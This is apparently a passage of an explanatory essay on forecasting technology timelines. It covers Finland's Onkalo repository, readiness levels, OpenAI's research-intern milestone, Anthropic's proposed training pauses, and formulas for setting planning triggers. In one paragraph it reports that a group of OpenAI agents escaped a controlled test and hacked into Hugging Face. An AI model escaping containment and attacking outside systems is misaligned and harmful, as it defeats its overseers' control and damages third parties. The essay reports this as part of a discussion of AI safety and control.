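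The last stage went more slowly. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and the ministry asked the nuclear regulator, STUK, for its opinion by the end of 2023, but had to extend that deadline three times. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that Posiva had switched to a different clay for the barrier around the canisters and had to show that it would work for at least tens of thousands of years, which is too long to test directly.

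STUK approved the safety case on 4 August 2026, according to Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026). The government granted the licence on 22 October, and OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* reports that it is the world's first for a geological repository for nuclear fuel. Posiva still has to finish its trials and get STUK's permission to start, and it had announced no starting date when UA.News' *Finland grants licence to Onkalo nuclear fuel repository* appeared. If the first canister is buried in 2027, the project will be about seven years late on a 37-year plan, whereas ITER's start has slipped by 18 years on a ten-year plan.

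Delays at Onkalo were also tolerable because used fuel has to cool in pools for 20 to 50 years anyway. And Finland may have been lucky or unusually patient. After a 1982 law, the US government promised to start taking used fuel from power companies by 1998, but Nevada fought the chosen site, and the country still has nowhere to bury the fuel. The two countries started at almost the same time with much the same science. Local consent explains much of the difference, and none of the six questions covers it.

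### Technology readiness levels

Engineers often rate a technology's readiness for use on a scale that NASA began developing in the 1970s, which now has nine technology readiness levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 3, an experiment shows that the central idea works, and at level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions. At level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. In 1999, auditors at the US General Accounting Office advised the Pentagon to bring new technologies to level 7, a prototype working in its real setting, before designing weapons around them.

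The scale is useful for finding the least mature part of a design. But it measures only what people have already demonstrated, not how long the next level will take. Quantum engineers had proofs in the late 1990s that error correction could work, but they didn't show a surface code improving as it grew until 2024. Mature parts can also fail to work together, and a part can drop back down the scale when its material changes, as happened with Posiva's clay. The levels don't measure cost or demand either. Concorde reached level 9 and flew passengers for 27 years, but airlines bought only 14 of them.

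The scale fits AI badly because a system's level depends on the job it is doing. A language model might be at level 9 for translating a letter and level 2 for running a hospital. An engineer can list a rocket's engines, tanks and guidance system and give each a level, but there is no parts list for superintelligence, so nobody can tell which part is delaying it.

### What AI companies can schedule

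A data centre resembles a solar farm more than it resembles ITER, because it consists of long rows of identical racks filled with identical chips, and builders have already put up many data centres. Its owner can find out years ahead how much power the local grid can supply and how many chips the factories expect to make. Anyone with access can count the megawatts and the chips. Delays are still likely. Flyvbjerg's database has no category for data centres, but buildings in general run 58 per cent over budget.

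A company may have a sound plan for ten times as much computing by 2028 and still only be able to guess what abilities will result, because scaling laws don't predict which new jobs a larger model can do.

OpenAI has nevertheless set dates for AI abilities. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, its head, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

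Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published when it announced the milestone. Its research organisation logs 3.1 working days by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. The median researcher who uses coding agents uses more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, so they could be just as high if the agents achieved nothing. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes OpenAI as saying that "we are still learning how to measure" this kind of research.

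OpenAI's March 2028 target has funding and one completed milestone, but it lacks published steps between the intern and the researcher and a test that outsiders could apply. OpenAI itself decided that it had met the intern goal, which also left out what may be the hardest part. Agents now take part in every stage of the company's research, but Help Net Security reports that they still rarely did high-level planning, such as deciding what to study. IBM's 2023 qubit target similarly left out error rates. Meeting the intern date is some evidence that OpenAI understands its own rate of progress. The evidence would be stronger if the company had said in advance which tasks would count and had asked someone else to assess them.

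### Dates that depend on choices

OpenAI may also choose to miss its date. It says it doesn't know how to let AI improve itself safely without any human involvement, and that development should depend on keeping human control. Earlier in 2026, a group of its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training while it improved security. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

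That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is his fear that a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He now argues that "an extra year or two" of work could greatly reduce the risk.

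WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic has postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research continues and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Tech Trenches notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October.

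Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei says would help. The real delay would be shorter, since companies could keep working with their older models during each wait.

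A forecast of superintelligence therefore has to include a forecast of what people will decide. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of success by 2030 if nobody slows down and 20 per cent if governments impose long waits, and thinks both policies equally likely. Her overall figure is:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

She should publish all three numbers, because government readers want to know what difference the policy makes. In 1976, American fusion planners similarly gave a separate date for each level of funding.

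### How to plan without a date

Some preparation is useful no matter when the technology arrives. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These fixes would make a superintelligence harder to steal, and they also protect the company from ordinary thieves now. Much the same reasoning applies to replacing encryption before anyone knows when a quantum computer will break it.

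For more expensive steps, a government or company can agree in advance to act when a measurement reaches a certain level. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system suggested by Amodei, in which developers would have to show that a model has specific safety properties once it reaches a set level of capability, though he doesn't specify any levels.

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If a measure is doubling steadily, the trigger should be no higher than:

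danger level / 2^((measuring time + response time)/doubling time)

Suppose a government wants trained inspectors in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours. Measuring AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, takes four months, and training the inspectors takes another twelve. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles four times in those 16 months, so the government must start when the horizon is 1,000/16, or about 63 hours. If the doubling time falls to three months, the government must start at about 25 hours. A threshold that left enough time when the government chose it can therefore become too late if progress speeds up.

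The measure also has to track the ability people are worried about. OpenAI proposes to base thresholds largely on perplexity, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 7 means that a model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to measure, but a trigger that relied on it alone could miss some gains, because further training by trial and error can make a model much better at a job without making it better at predicting text.

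The cost of being wrong in each direction determines how precise a date a planner needs. Ignoring side effects, preparation is worthwhile if:

chance of arrival in time > cost of preparing / loss avoided

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if a dangerous system arrives before 2029. It is worth buying if the probability of that arrival is above 2 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion by about then at more than 50 per cent, and Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent, so both should buy the safeguard. If it costs $20 billion, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and only Kokotajlo should buy it.

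People also disagree about whether stopping AI development would do more harm than continuing it. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Häggström wants the companies to stop because he thinks they are heading for a catastrophe and nobody can tell how close it is. Slowing down, as Amodei prefers, would prevent too little harm if Häggström is right about the danger, but if he is wrong, stopping would mean that some patients die waiting for treatments that could have come sooner. A better estimate of when superintelligence will arrive would not settle this, because they also disagree about how likely it is that companies can make it safe.

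Acting on an early forecast date is riskiest when the action is hard to undo. A company can restart a training run after six weeks, but a country that closes its medical schools because it expects machines to replace doctors by 2030 will be short of doctors for many years if the machines are late, because training a new specialist takes more than a decade.
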